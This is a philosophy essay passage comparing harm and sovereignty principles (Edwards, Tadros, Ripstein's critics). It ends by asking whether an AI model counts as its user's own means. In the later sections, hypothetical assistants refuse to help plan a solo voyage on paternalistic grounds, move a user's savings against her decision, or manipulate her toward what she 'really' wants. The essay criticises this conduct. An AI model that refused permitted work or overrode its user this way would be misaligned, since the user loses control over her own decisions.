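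### Edwards on six harm principles

Edwards thinks that critics such as Ripstein and Duff have attacked only one of several harm principles. A harm principle might concern whether the prohibited conduct is harmful, whether prohibiting it would prevent harm, or whether the lawmaker aims to prevent harm. Each of these could be a requirement for every criminal law or just one good ground among others, which makes six principles. Mill's is a requirement about the purpose for which people use power. Feinberg's treats preventing harm as only one good ground for a prohibition, so it doesn't imply that a harmless trespass must go unpunished.

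Edwards defends a stricter version than Feinberg's, in which a legislature may make something a crime only if doing so would probably prevent harm. To apply this to the nap, he compares two worlds that differ only in their law. In the first, all trespass is a crime, and in the second, only harmful trespass is. More people in the second world would probably let themselves into houses they believed to be empty, and some would find the occupants at home. Some owners would spend more on locks, and others who could not afford them would enjoy their homes less. The first world would probably contain less harm, so the principle permits a ban on all trespass even though many of the acts it covers are harmless.

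Critics object that this gives the wrong reason. Hamish Stewart, another legal philosopher, says that on such a view the law against rape would rest on the harm that allowing it would do to others, not on the wrong to the victim. Edwards has a good answer. His principle adds a condition on criminal law but doesn't claim to explain why rape or trespass is wrong. A legislator can consistently hold that only wrongs should be crimes, forbid rape because it wrongs the victim, and add that no ban is justified unless it will also prevent some harm.

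Another objection is that the principle rules out almost no bans. It would allow a ban on picking daisies, since this would prevent a few back injuries. Stewart imagines a society in which the thought of people drinking carrot juice traumatizes enough citizens to disrupt their lives, so that banning it would prevent harm too. Edwards replies that a full statement of the principle would also compare a ban with other means of prevention and with doing nothing. This helps, but much of the protection for carrot juice then comes from a judgement about a ban's drawbacks and alternatives.

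The remaining disagreement with Ripstein is small, and Edwards identifies it in a footnote. Suppose a group trespasses harmlessly at night, nobody will ever detect them, and stopping them would prevent no harm. Edwards doubts that the state may still use criminal law, knowing that doing so will harm the trespassers and their families in ways the state cannot fully control. On Ripstein's view, the owners' rights are reason enough to use it. Edwards's doubt seems sensible as a view about when to send people to prison, but the trespassers would still be using land that isn't theirs.

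Mara wants to know which decisions are hers and whether an uncle, a bank or an assistant would wrong her by taking one over, which is not mainly a question about criminal law. Edwards protects a harm principle from Ripstein's nap example by limiting the principle to what a state may punish. He does not try to show that harm marks the edge of a person's domain, so the example remains an objection to that view.

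### What sovereignty leaves out

In *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, Tadros (2011) criticizes both sides. He argues that harm principles cannot explain why the state may stop people from interfering with acts of self-sacrifice. Suppose Mara decides to give her $30,000 to a cousin, though this will leave her worse off, and an admirer secretly blocks the transfer. She ends up richer than she had planned. The cousin is poorer than he would have been, but the money was not yet his. If anyone has a complaint, it is Mara, but her complaint is hard to explain in terms of her welfare. The sovereignty principle can explain it, because the admirer made a decision about her money.

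Tadros objects that the sovereignty principle lets criminal law prevent harm only where the harm also interferes with somebody's sovereignty. He finds this unattractive even for ordinary adults, and worse for people who lack the capacity for sovereignty. A newborn baby has no plans and cannot yet set ends of the kind Ripstein describes, and surely the main reason to forbid people to hurt her is that it hurts her.

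Tadros also questions Ripstein's claim that someone who touches an unconscious woman co-opts her powers. He finds this odd because a person in a coma has no power to do anything. Ripstein has a fair reply for a patient under anaesthetic. Her body remains hers while she sleeps, just as the apple remained Mara's after she put it down, and she will soon use her body again. The reply is much weaker for a patient who will never wake, and it hardly helps with the baby. Tadros concludes that any valid principle of criminalization will be complex and will draw on harm and interference with sovereignty as independent ideas.

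Wall (2023), in *Sovereignty and Consent*, also thinks the two principles complement each other and that neither has priority. This seems right as an account of the criminal law as a whole, which has to protect infants too. But it does not much weaken Ripstein's account where the person concerned is, like Mara, a competent adult with her own plans.

### Reckless voyages and helpful interference

If Mara sails alone into bad weather, Mill and Ripstein would both let her go. Mill's reasons depend partly on evidence. He says he will not rely on any idea of abstract right independent of utility. His strongest argument against public interference in personal conduct is that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. He also thinks people develop their faculties by making their own choices. Ripstein's reason is that the boat and the body are hers, and this does not depend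 on how well anybody chooses.

One of these reasons can apply without the other. Mill would allow a passer-by to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill says people should warn him, not stop him by force. A forecast storm is a danger of this kind, so Mara may go. But if Mill's main concern is that outsiders judge badly, his argument must weaken as their judgment improves. His argument about developing one's faculties would still hold, although it is less clear that this development would always matter more than preventing a drowning.

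Some harm principles would not protect Mara. Edwards points out that Raz's version counts harm to the agent herself, so it does not exclude a law against dangerous solo voyages. Even Mill's version requires us to look at who else the voyage affects, such as a lifeboat crew that may have to go out after her. If she had promised the $30,000 to a creditor, both Mill and Kant would let society hold her to the debt. If the only other person affected is an aunt who will worry, neither would stop her.

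The two views differ most over interference that does some good. Suppose a neighbour, a professional rigger, sees frayed rigging on Mara's boat the night before she sails. He knows she would refuse his help, but he replaces the rigging perfectly at his own expense, and she never finds out. On Ripstein's account, he has wronged her as the fluoridating dentist wronged his patient.

Under Mill's principle, the neighbour should have left the boat alone, because Mara's own good did not entitle him to override her. But society may punish him only to prevent harm to somebody, and Mara is safer than she was. Edwards's approach could justify a general ban on tampering with other people's boats, because most tampering is less skilled than this. The case for the ban would then depend on how often tampering goes badly. If nearly all of it were as good as the neighbour's, there would be little reason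 to keep the ban, but on Ripstein's account Mara's complaint against him would be unchanged. Most people would probably think her complaint fairly small, and the harm view explains that better than Ripstein does.

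## The objection that freedom cannot say what is mine

To count the nap as a harm, a defender of Mill had to assume that the bed belonged to the homeowner. Several critics think Ripstein has to make the same kind of assumption everywhere. He would say the rigger wronged Mara because the boat was hers, but he would then have to explain what made it hers. If the explanation comes from property law or some theory of justice, it doesn't come from freedom, even though Kant presents freedom as the right on which all her other rights depend.

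### The circle

Kyla Ebels-Duggan raised the objection in a critical notice of *Force and Freedom* in 2011. A year later Valentini, in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, set it out claim by claim. In a shorter version, it goes like this:

1. Freedom justifies all of a person's other rights.
2. A person is free when nobody else controls her own means.
3. Her own means are the means she has a right to.

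So we can't tell whether Mara is free until we know what she has a right to. In that case, her freedom can't be what gives her those rights.

Ripstein is committed to the claim about justification. In a passage Valentini quotes, he says that independence "carries the justificatory burden of the entire argument", from the ban on injuring people to the separation of powers. He can't easily give up the claim about rights either. A policeman who grabs a thief stops him from using what he is holding for his own purposes, but nobody thinks this violates the thief's independence. A person's own means therefore can't be whatever he holds. Valentini adds that the theory would otherwise approve whatever distribution of things exists now, however it came about.

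Valentini thinks Ripstein's examples seem convincing only because readers bring their own ideas about rights to them. In one example, Sam opens a shop next to John's and takes his customers by charging less. Ripstein says John is still his own master. This assumes that people have a right to what they gain in a free market, whatever the results. Rawls did not accept that assumption, because he thought market outcomes need correcting when they become too unequal. A follower of Rawls could agree with Ripstein that John should control his own means, but disagree about which means are his.

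A deeper difficulty is whether anyone may own things at all. Kant postulates (6:246) that it must be possible to have external objects as one's own. Ripstein defends this by arguing that when one person owns a thing, nobody else loses anything they already had, whereas a ban on ownership would restrict people for the sake of something other than freedom. Ebels-Duggan answers that nobody loses anything in a world without ownership either. If Mara can't own a boat, then no boat is among her means, and she still has full control over the means she does have. This objection seems harder to answer than the point about shops, because it implies that Ripstein's definition can't settle whether there should be property at all.

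Ebels-Duggan finds the same problem in Ripstein's argument for public roads. Ripstein says a state must provide roads because private owners who held all the land around someone could otherwise decide whom she was able to meet. But the neighbours have only declined to let her cross their land, not forbidden her to meet anyone, much as the customer who bought the last quart of milk declined to leave it for the next shopper. Ebels-Duggan concludes that any state that enforces the acquired rights it has handed out will appear to secure everyone's freedom, however it distributes them. That would seem to include a state that gave all the land to one family.

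### Wright's dilemma

Wright argues that purposiveness covers too little and also too much, unless Ripstein defines it by people's entitlements, which leads back into the circle.

Independence covers too little because it leaves out threats. Wright argues that the gunman doesn't choose the dancer's ends, since nobody can choose them for her. Ripstein might say that the gunman chooses her actions instead. Wright replies that for Kant every action has an end, which the agent has to set herself (6:384–385), so the dancer chooses her actions too. Wright also imagines someone who has to shoot a third person or be shot. If he shoots, the threat may reduce his punishment, but he is still to blame, and he couldn't be to blame unless he had made a choice. These arguments don't really weaken the reading on which the gunman wrongs the dancer by deciding what her body is for. But that reading assumes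 that the body is hers, so it also depends on an entitlement.

The milk example shows that purposiveness covers too much. Suppose the shopper stops at the only local store on her way home and has no time to go anywhere else. She can choose to buy milk there this evening while a quart is on the shelf, but once another customer takes the last one, she can only wish to. By Kant's own distinction between choice and wish, she has lost the ability to set that end and pursue it with her money. Ripstein says that the other customer merely changed the world around her. Wright replies that what a person can do with her means depends on that world.

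If we describe her end more broadly, as getting milk somewhere at some time, she can still set it, but the other customer hasn't frustrated it. The case then no longer shows how someone can frustrate a purpose and leave purposiveness intact.

Wright then supposes that the shopper lives in a food desert, an area with hardly any fresh food for sale, and that this store is the only one she can reach. Perhaps she has a right to find milk there. If so, the customer who takes the last quart may wrong her, even though he does what he did before and never touches her money. Ripstein could reply that she would hold such a right against the state, which must support people who can't provide for themselves, and not against another customer. That is probably the better view, but it is about who owes what to whom, and nobody could work it out just from the idea that each person controls her own means.

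The remaining option is to define purposiveness as the ability to pursue ends with whatever one is entitled to use. Wright says this makes the theory circular, although the right to one's own body, which everyone has without any help from institutions, may reduce the problem only a little. If people had rights to their bodies and to nothing else, everyone would still fully control everything that was theirs. Wright thinks such a system would surely be unjust, but Ripstein couldn't explain the injustice as a lack of freedom.

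Ripstein introduced purposiveness to answer an old objection, which he traces to Samuel Taylor Coleridge and which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart restated. The objection is that liberty doesn't limit itself, so any society has to decide which liberties to favour. Ripstein answered that one person's control over their own means never conflicts with another's. Wright points out that someone who defines freedom as the absence of interference could get the same harmony by adding the same list of entitlements. That seems correct, because the list is what prevents the conflicts. We still need to know where the list comes from.

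### Replies that accept or break the circle

Ripstein answered Valentini in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy* (2012). He says that the apparent circle comes from misunderstanding Kant's idea of a right. In his view, Kantian rights are partly indeterminate, but this is not a problem for the theory.

Ripstein makes a more general defence in *Property and Sovereignty*, where he is discussing property and not answering these critics. He says circularity is fatal when we try to explain one thing by another. If somebody explains property by the owner's autonomy, but has to cite the rules of property to say which kind of autonomy matters, he has explained nothing. Ripstein adapts a comparison from the philosopher Leif Wenar, who says the concept of an interest is like butter, half solid at room temperature. Melted butter takes the shape of any container, so it can't explain why the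 container has that shape. But Ripstein says circularity is "less obviously a vice" in a theory that only tries to show clearly how a set of ideas fit together.

Ripstein's later defence has some merit. A reader can learn chess from a manual that explains the king and check in terms of each other, but she won't learn from it who owns the chess set. Similarly, Ripstein can show how ownership, permission and trespass are connected without showing that any particular thing is Mara's. In *Force and Freedom*, however, he said that people's other rights must derive from their freedom, and the later defence doesn't support that broader claim.

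Ripstein also remarks in the 2017 article that challenges to someone's authority are "retail rather than wholesale". He thinks we can ask whether the seller had good title to Mara's boat, but not whether anybody could ever be in charge of a boat. Ebels-Duggan's question is wholesale. Ripstein answers it by moving from the claim that nobody is in charge of another person to the claim that nobody is in charge of another person's things, and he takes this to justify property presumptively. It shows that property is compatible with independence, but Ebels-Duggan had not denied that.

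In *The Right to Freedom*, Love (2025) tries to break the circle by starting from each person's capacity to set ends and direct her own conduct. Murder destroys this capacity, and drugging someone without her consent impairs it, so we can see that both violate her freedom before we know who owns what. A ban on assault takes no freedom from the attacker, because he never had a right to direct anyone's conduct except his own. On this account, the innate right doesn't presuppose the system of rights that it supports.

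That is a good answer for bodies, but Love doesn't extend it to boats. Rights hold between beings who can choose, and since a boat can't choose, nobody is born into a rightful relationship with one. So innate right leaves most rights over things open, and citizens have to settle them together through democratic government. Love compares this to deciding which side of the road to drive on. Neither side is the right one until a law picks one, and then each driver has a duty to keep to that side and a right that others do the same.

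### Freedom without rights

Valentini also objects that freedom defined by rights doesn't match what people mean by the word. It implies that a burglar serving a just sentence has lost no freedom, while most people would say that he has lost a great deal and deserved to. Ripstein himself sometimes seems to use the word in this ordinary sense. He describes coercion as the limitation of freedom, and he says that using force to rescue a kidnapper's victim coerces the kidnapper. If the rescue limits the kidnapper's freedom, Ripstein must be counting the means the kidnapper happens to have, not only those he has a right to use as he is using them.

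Valentini proposes that each person has a right to a certain amount of freedom, and that separate principles should determine how much. We could then say without contradiction that the burglar has justly lost some freedom. The proposal requires a way to measure freedom, and she notes that anyone devising one would have to decide whether to count only the number of options or also their quality.

Ebels-Duggan suggests a definition of external freedom that doesn't mention rights. A person is externally free if she can move her body through space in pursuit of her ends without others getting in her way. This definition might also supply the missing argument for property. If anyone could take whatever Mara put down, she couldn't carry out any plan that needed more things than she could hold. Having to leave other people's things alone restricts her much less.

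Pallikkathayil replies that whether property increases freedom depends on what people want to do. Someone who wants to live as a nomadic hunter-gatherer may face less interference if nobody owns anything, so we have to decide whose ends count before we can say that it does. Hart made a similar point about the rules of debate, which stop people from speaking whenever they like but secure a more valuable liberty in return, rather than a greater amount of it.

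Love raises the same difficulty for everyone who wants a morally neutral definition of freedom. If only interference with what a person has a right to do makes her unfree, then the definition relies on rights. If every interference counts, then a slave with enough choices might be freer than he would be without a master. Together, these replies make it doubtful that freedom defined without rights could determine what belongs to Mara either. They don't show that Ripstein's derivation works, but they make the opposing view much less attractive as an alternative.

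### Pallikkathayil on what institutions must settle

Pallikkathayil responds by making the definition openly normative, so that a person has external freedom insofar as she has effective rights against other people. Pallikkathayil accepts Ebels-Duggan's objections to Ripstein and starts the argument with the body rather than trying to save Kant's postulate about property.

Pallikkathayil claims that if Mara had no right to her body, the idea of freedom wouldn't apply to her at all. If other people could use her as they use a tool, anything she called hers, such as a boat, would really be theirs, so she must belong to herself to own anything else. It would be circular to argue instead that Mara is less free without this right, since she is free only by having rights.

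This doesn't settle exactly what her right to her body includes. Hasan notes that the problems that affect property without a state, such as drawing boundaries and resolving disputes, also affect bodily rights. Hasan asks whether Kant should have treated bodies too as political constructions, as Pallikkathayil argued in 2017. Pallikkathayil describes three problems that people would face in a state of nature, where there are no public institutions: nobody has fixed the precise content of their rights, nobody has authority to judge their disputes, and nobody can assure the others that everyone will comply.

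The wisest person on the coast couldn't solve these problems by issuing rules. Kant's innate right includes equality, so nobody starts out with a right that others lack, including a right to decide what everyone's rights are. People must therefore hold that right jointly, and they can exercise it only through a shared procedure. Pallikkathayil infers that a legitimate state must be democratic, whether its citizens vote on laws or choose representatives to do so. Ripstein requires only that officials act for public purposes.

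The requirement of democracy also helps answer the worry that any assignment of rights would count as freedom. Citizens who make law together must be able to speak, associate and think for themselves. They also need food, water and shelter, and some way of reaching each other, which gives the state a reason to build roads. So the state that gave all the land to one family would not meet the requirement, at least if everyone else then depended on the family for food or passage. Ripstein objects to extreme poverty because it leaves one person with the power of life and death over another. Pallikkathayil agrees that the state must prevent extreme poverty, but doubts that his definition of freedom can explain why, since the poor person still controls the few things she has and so counts as free under it.

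It may be a mistake to rest so much on citizens' work as legislators, since a foreign resident who can't vote needs food as much as a citizen does. Even so, Pallikkathayil shows how a theory can admit that freedom gets much of its content from law and still condemn some laws in the name of freedom. Within those limits, legislators could help the poor through subsidies, a basic income or public jobs, and the innate right doesn't determine which. In a country that recognizes private savings, someone who spends Mara's $30,000 without her permission wrongs her. If another country held its boats in common and assigned them by lot, she would have no complaint when somebody else drew the boat she wanted. In both countries, the rule would be that nobody else may decide what her means are for.

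### Gardner's challenge

Gardner observes that even if nobody else is in charge of Mara, she may not be in charge of herself either, because it may be that nobody is. This mattered little when the question was what others may do to her, but it is a more serious problem when the question is who may use a thing. If no other person is in charge of an idle boat, it doesn't follow that Mara is. The boat might be open to anyone who wants to sail it, and a further argument would have to show why one person may keep the others off.

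Gardner finds no such argument in *Private Wrongs*, so he tries to build one from Joseph Raz's work. According to Raz, the usual way to justify an authority is to show that people act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow its directions than if they don't. Gardner suggests that private property may be justified by its overall results. This applies Raz's test to the whole system rather than to each owner's decisions, so Mara may waste her boat without losing her authority over it. Gardner thinks such a system would need safeguards. It might take some decisions away from owners because the stakes are too high, let other people review certain decisions on limited grounds, or divide the title to a thing among several people.

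Gardner thinks that appealing to the value of freedom does little to support owners, because other people's freedom is at stake too. If a woman fills her beautiful garden with junk, she is free to do so because other people aren't free to clear it away. When she orders them off, the law backs her up, by force if necessary. Gardner sees no general reason to think that her freedom matters more than theirs. He adds that an owner may well be a corporation, whose freedom has no separate value because it has no life of its own to live.

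Ripstein's article on property suggests a partial answer. He discusses a view he finds in Hume and the early Rawls, that the benefits of a practice justify having a strict rule but nobody may appeal to those benefits when applying it. He says his own view might agree with this one, provided both share the plain rule against interfering with other people's things. Gardner and Ripstein could then give the same verdict on the rigger. Mara's authority over the boat would hold against him on either view, because noticing a frayed rope entitles nobody to reopen the case for property.

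Gardner and Pallikkathayil would still disagree about what legislators should consider when deciding which things people can own. Gardner would ask how well each system works. Pallikkathayil lets legislators consider whether a system is stable or easy to corrupt, but thinks they would exceed their mandate if they set out to maximize welfare. Gardner seems at least partly right, because many systems of property are compatible with everyone's independence, and it would be odd to choose among them without asking how people fare under each.

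One can also defend the sovereignty principle without Kant's premises, by arguing that people should accept it because it benefits everyone. This argument supports duties not to harm others, but it supports duties to help them only where a further agreement to cooperate would also benefit everyone. It avoids the circularity if we can tell what benefits people without first knowing their rights. But a person with no property gains much less from a rule against taking things than someone with three boats does, so she may reasonably ask why she should accept the existing distribution as the starting point.

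### A shout, a shadow and fumes

Even if everyone agreed on who owned what, it might be unclear when one person had used or damaged another's means. Nick Sage (2018), in *Freedom and Force*, a review of a collection of essays on Ripstein's legal philosophy, focuses on the problematic role of individual choice in the theory. Three borderline cases, a shout, a shadow and some fumes, suggest that the idea of choice alone doesn't settle whether someone has used or damaged another's means.

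In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein himself gives the example of someone who shouts and startles a person standing at the edge of a cliff, but never touches her. Ripstein says that we can't tell whether he wronged her by counting the molecules of air he pushed in her direction. We also can't tell by asking whether he used her body. If she has a right not to be startled in a dangerous place, he interfered with something of hers. Otherwise, he merely made a noise.

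Suppose Mara's neighbour builds a tall shed that shades the yard where she dries her sails. If this case is like that of the man who takes down his own fence and exposes the next field to the wind, the neighbour has only changed the world in which Mara acts. She might reply that she was using the sunlight and he took it. They disagree about whether the sunlight was among her means.

If the neighbour strips paint and the fumes drift into her cabin, she seems to have a much better complaint, because he has put something into her boat and her lungs. But physical contact can't be the whole test, because the smell of his dinner also gets into her cabin, and nobody could live next door to anyone else without some contact of this kind. They need a rule about how much is too much, and people in different places could reasonably adopt different rules.

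These cases don't undermine the clear ones. However we decide about shadows, the dentist used his patient's teeth and the napper used the owner's bed. Ripstein can also say that he expected rights to be indeterminate in borderline cases. Still, we can tell whether someone has used another person's means only after we have settled what those means include. This is easy to overlook with teeth and beds because people settled that question long ago.

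People may not yet have settled who owns a new kind of thing. If the assistant is Mara's, then on Ripstein's account the provider may not decide what she uses it for, even out of concern for her safety. If it belongs to the provider, the assistant's refusal to look for a boat resembles Mara's refusal to share her umbrella, unless the provider has promised her otherwise. Both consequences follow from what ownership is, but the idea of ownership doesn't show whether Mara or the provider is the owner.

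The Kantian view does rule out some ways of deciding. Neither Mara nor the provider can settle the matter for both of them just by declaring that the assistant is theirs, because that would claim a power over the other that the other does not have in return. Nor could a legislature settle it by giving the provider authority over Mara's body. The law already treats Mara's savings as hers, so if the assistant moved the $30,000 against her decision, it would be using her means, whoever owned the assistant.

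## The view that the assistant is the user's own means

Mara could use a pen to write to the boat's seller and her car to drive to the harbour. The company that made the pen has no say in what she writes, and if she forges a signature with it, she is the forger. On the simplest view of AI assistants, the same is true of an assistant that she asks to find a boat. It is another thing she uses to pursue her ends, and anyone who turned it against her decisions would wrong her, as the rigger did when he worked on her boat. This view requires that the assistant be a thing, because nobody can own a person, and that Mara have title to it, because someone who borrows a car must give it back when the owner wants it.

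### Persons, things and deeds

Kant defines a person as a subject to whom we can impute actions, and a thing as anything to which we can't (6:223). To impute a deed to someone is to judge that he was its author, or free cause, and that he must answer for it under a law. If a wave throws Mara's boat against a neighbour's, the wave causes the damage, but we can't hold it to account. If the boat broke loose because Mara tied it carelessly, she must answer for the damage even though she didn't intend it. Kant calls an unintended transgression of this sort a fault, and reserves "crime" for a transgression that the agent knows to be one.

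Cleverness doesn't make something a person in this sense. Kant contrasts human choice with "brute choice", which impulse alone determines. Human beings have impulses too, but they can act on a principle instead. A horse has only brute choice, so it counts as a thing even though it can learn and feel pain. Kant condemns cruelty to animals as a failure of virtue, but people can still own horses. By the same reasoning, evidence that an assistant had feelings would not by itself rule out owning it.

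If the assistant is a thing, it can't wrong anybody. Suppose it empties Mara's account against her decision. If its maker built it to do that or carelessly released a product that was likely to go wrong, or if a thief took control of it, she has a complaint against a person. If nobody was at fault, she has had bad luck, as she would if lightning struck her mast. Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, similarly assumes that trespass requires a moral agent, meaning someone with the capacities needed to bear moral duties. So when someone says that an assistant wronged its user, we should ask which person wronged the user through it.

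### Whether an assistant chooses

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, gives a Kantian reason for counting AI systems as things. Engineers call a system autonomous if it learns for itself how to act in a wide range of situations. They give it objectives, rewards or constraints, and it develops behaviour that satisfies them, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. Kantian autonomy requires the ability to choose which incentives to take as one's reason for acting. A machine might have several competing "incentives", but it can't make that choice. It follows whichever ones best satisfy its performance measures. Wright concludes that a programmer can make a machine do what is right, but can't make it freely choose to do so because it is right.

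Human brains also follow physical laws, but Kant doesn't claim to observe freedom in human beings. He says that no experience could supply an example of it, and that we know of it only through the moral law, which we recognize as binding on us. He denies that freedom is the ability to choose for or against that law, although he admits that people often act against it. An assistant therefore wouldn't show that it was free by sometimes disobeying its instructions.

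This makes it hard to prove that a machine lacks freedom, since outward behaviour doesn't settle whether people are free either. Wright's argument is more convincing as a claim about the burden of proof. Kumar takes that approach in *Kantian Agency and the AI Question*, holding that AI remains a thing unless it shows the ability to act freely as an intelligence. An assistant may write "I decided to warn you", but that is weak evidence of such an ability, because the assistant learned from human writing, where such sentences are common. For now, it seems reasonable to treat assistants as things, though Kant's theory offers no test that would settle the question.

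Even so, an assistant differs from a pen because it has to work out what Mara wants from what she tells it. Wright discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks we should build machines that pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Such a machine would always have an incentive to ask before acting. But Russell understands people's objectives as preferences over their whole future lives, and Wright thinks this could lead a machine to override their choices. She imagines declining a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. The machine might infer that she "really" wants the treatment and then force or manipulate her into having it. Wright thinks it should respect her refusal first, and only then help her with the fear.

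If an assistant treated Mara's instructions merely as evidence about what would be good for her, she would not in practice be deciding what it did. It might still be her property, like a car whose steering pulls to one side, but it would be a poor means to her ends. The comparison with ordinary tools works best for an assistant that, like an automatic gearbox, fills in the details and leaves the destination to her.

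### Rightful machines

In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright also describes what she calls rightful machines, which are autonomous machine agents that respect the authority of legitimate law. Legitimate public law generally takes priority over private ethical judgment when the two conflict, because no private person has the authority to settle disputes about rights for everyone else. Wright adds that a law that violates fundamental rights has no such authority, but a law that is unwise, or unjust in some other way, may still have it.

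On this proposal, a machine should first of all meet duties of right, and not act on its designers' ethical opinions where those conflict with the law. This is a sensible place to start because duties of right don't require a good motive, so a payment by a machine with no motives can discharge a debt.

The practical difficulty is that laws conflict. In Wright's example, one statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, accepting both duties would let us derive any duty at all. Some logicians avoid this by restricting what we may infer from a conflict. Wright thinks they miss the point, because the court still has to decide whether to punish.

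Wright's alternative lists each consistent set of conclusions that the rules and facts allow. What she calls "skeptical" reasoning would accept only the conclusions that all the sets share, which here is just that there is a killer who is a minor. "Credulous" reasoning requires choosing exactly one set, so either the court must punish or it need not. She proposes to implement this with answer set programming, in which a program generates the possible sets, and then to require the selection of one. Her Kantian premises seem to imply that a private machine shouldn't make that selection in a disputed case. It would have to follow a ruling by a court or other public authority, or stop and ask for one.

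A machine that reliably followed the law would still be a tool. It would have no duties, just as a lock has no duty to keep thieves out. The people who build and use it would have them. Mara would lose nothing if her assistant refused to steer the boat through someone's fishing nets, because she never had a right to do that. But if it refused to look for a boat on the grounds that solo sailing is foolish, the refusal would reflect somebody's private judgment about how she should live, and no duty of right would support it.

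A machine that enforced the law against Mara would raise a further problem. Kant says that a person with the right to impute actions judicially (with legal effect) is a judge or a court. An assistant doesn't take on that role by declining to help with a theft, but it would be doing a court's work if it fined Mara or locked up her savings, and whoever set it up to do so would need public authority. So a rightful machine can remain a tool as long as it only keeps its own operations within the law.

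### If an assistant could choose

If an assistant did have choice in Kant's sense, Mara's purchase of it would be void for the same reason as a contract of slavery, since the seller would have had no right over it to transfer. She could still refuse it access to her savings, but she couldn't put it to work without its agreement.

Kumar asks whether a person and an AI might relate as two persons, as a person and a thing she has a right to, or under Kant's household category, as a right to "a person akin to a thing". A servant in the household category takes orders but is still a person whose deeds we can impute to them, so an assistant without choice couldn't be one. An assistant with choice could work for Mara only within the limits Kant sets on hired labour. It would also need some real way to refuse, and an agreement that its maker had trained it to give would be hard to take seriously.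 The maker couldn't own it either, so anyone who thinks assistants are persons has to reject both Mara's title and the maker's.

### A model on the user's own computer

The second premise is most plausible for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Suppose Mara downloads one and runs it on a laptop she owns. The assistant then works without the maker's help, and would keep working if the maker went out of business. Even here, "her assistant" can refer to the laptop, the model or the text the model produces, and she doesn't have the same rights over each.

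She owns the laptop, so everyone else must leave it alone. If a stranger broke in and changed how the assistant behaved, he would be using her machine for his own ends, even if the assistant gave better advice afterwards. His skill would not excuse him any more than the rigger's did. She has this right no matter who wrote the software, just as a driver has a right to her car even if the manufacturer holds patents on the engine.

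The model is a file, and many people can have a copy at once. Mara usually needs a licence to use hers. Some licences allow almost any use, while others forbid certain uses or set conditions on altering the model and passing it on. Kant discusses a similar arrangement in his remarks on the unauthorized reprinting of books (6:289–290). Someone who buys a book owns the physical copy, but the book is also a speech to the public in the author's name, and a publisher needs the author's permission to deliver it. Kant thinks those who defend reprinting confuse ownership of the copy, which is a right to a thing, with the need for permission, which rests on a right against a person.

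The same distinction applies to Mara's licence. If she breaks one of its terms, the maker has a claim against her and can take her to court. That claim doesn't by itself give the maker ownership of part of her laptop or a right to enter it secretly and switch the assistant off. Kant's argument about books is harder to apply to the model itself, since a file of parameters isn't obviously a speech in anybody's name, so it is unclear how far his reasoning would support restrictions on copying a model. Legislatures and courts would have to decide, as they do with other rights whose boundaries are uncertain.

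The output is a separate case. If the assistant drafts an offer to the boat's seller, Mara decides whether to send it, and if she does, the offer is hers and binds her. She may be unable to stop others from copying the draft, because copyright law may not recognize an author where no human wrote the text. This hardly affects her independence, since a stranger who copies the draft doesn't decide what she will do with it. Controlling the output also doesn't give her new rights over other people. If the draft reproduces someone else's protected work, owning the laptop is no more of a defence than owning a photocopier would be.

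Suppose the local assistant refuses to plan a solo voyage. Its maker may have wanted it to refuse, but he hasn't interfered with Mara's laptop or her money. She got a tool with a limitation, like a car that won't go above a certain speed, and she has no right to a better one unless someone promised it to her. She can look for another program or plan the voyage with a paper chart. If the maker had instead hidden an instruction in the model to block her payments to boatyards, that would be an override, even though the model runs on her own laptop.

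The comparison with a car is a good one in this case, because Mara controls the machine that runs the model and has a lasting permission to use the model, even though she doesn't own its design. But this supports the view only for assistants that people run themselves. Someone who uses an assistant on a provider's computers has at most a claim under the provider's terms, so she would need another argument to call that assistant her own means.

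### The assistant as part of the user's mind

A bolder argument starts from the idea that some of the things people think with are parts of their minds. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, give the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape ninety degrees on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in her head takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when part of it happens outside.

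Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to belief. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the museum too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. If his notebook had given 51st Street, he would have gone there, so the notebook explains his action the way her memory explains hers.

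Otto's notebook is a good candidate for being part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can consult it easily, automatically accepts what he finds there, and consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. If Mara stores tide times and passwords in an assistant and consults it constantly, those entries might also qualify. The assistant's advice about which boat to buy is a weaker case, because she has not previously endorsed it.

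Automatic acceptance creates a particular difficulty for assistants. As Mara checks less of what her assistant tells her, it becomes more like Otto's notebook, but she also exercises less of the judgment that, for Kant, makes bad advice harmless to her freedom. It would be strange if giving up that judgment strengthened her claim to the assistant.

Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person". Carter and Palermos (2016), in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, develop this suggestion into an argument about assault. They argue that deliberately harming the part of a person responsible for her mental faculties is a personal assault. If the extended view of cognition is correct, a device can be such a part, so deliberately compromising it is plausibly an assault on her, not merely damage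 to her property. They cite a UK legal precedent under which injury to the parts of the body responsible for someone's mental faculties counts as bodily injury. They try to show only what would follow for ethics and law if minds extend into devices, not that minds do.

They also use a stricter test than Clark and Chalmers. A device belongs to a person's cognitive system only when the two continuously affect each other through feedback loops. A shopping list and phone numbers stored on a SIM card fail because the owner only reads them. A laptop or pen and paper can pass while someone uses it to work out a hard problem. An assistant that revises a route as Mara questions it would probably pass too, at least while they are working on the route.

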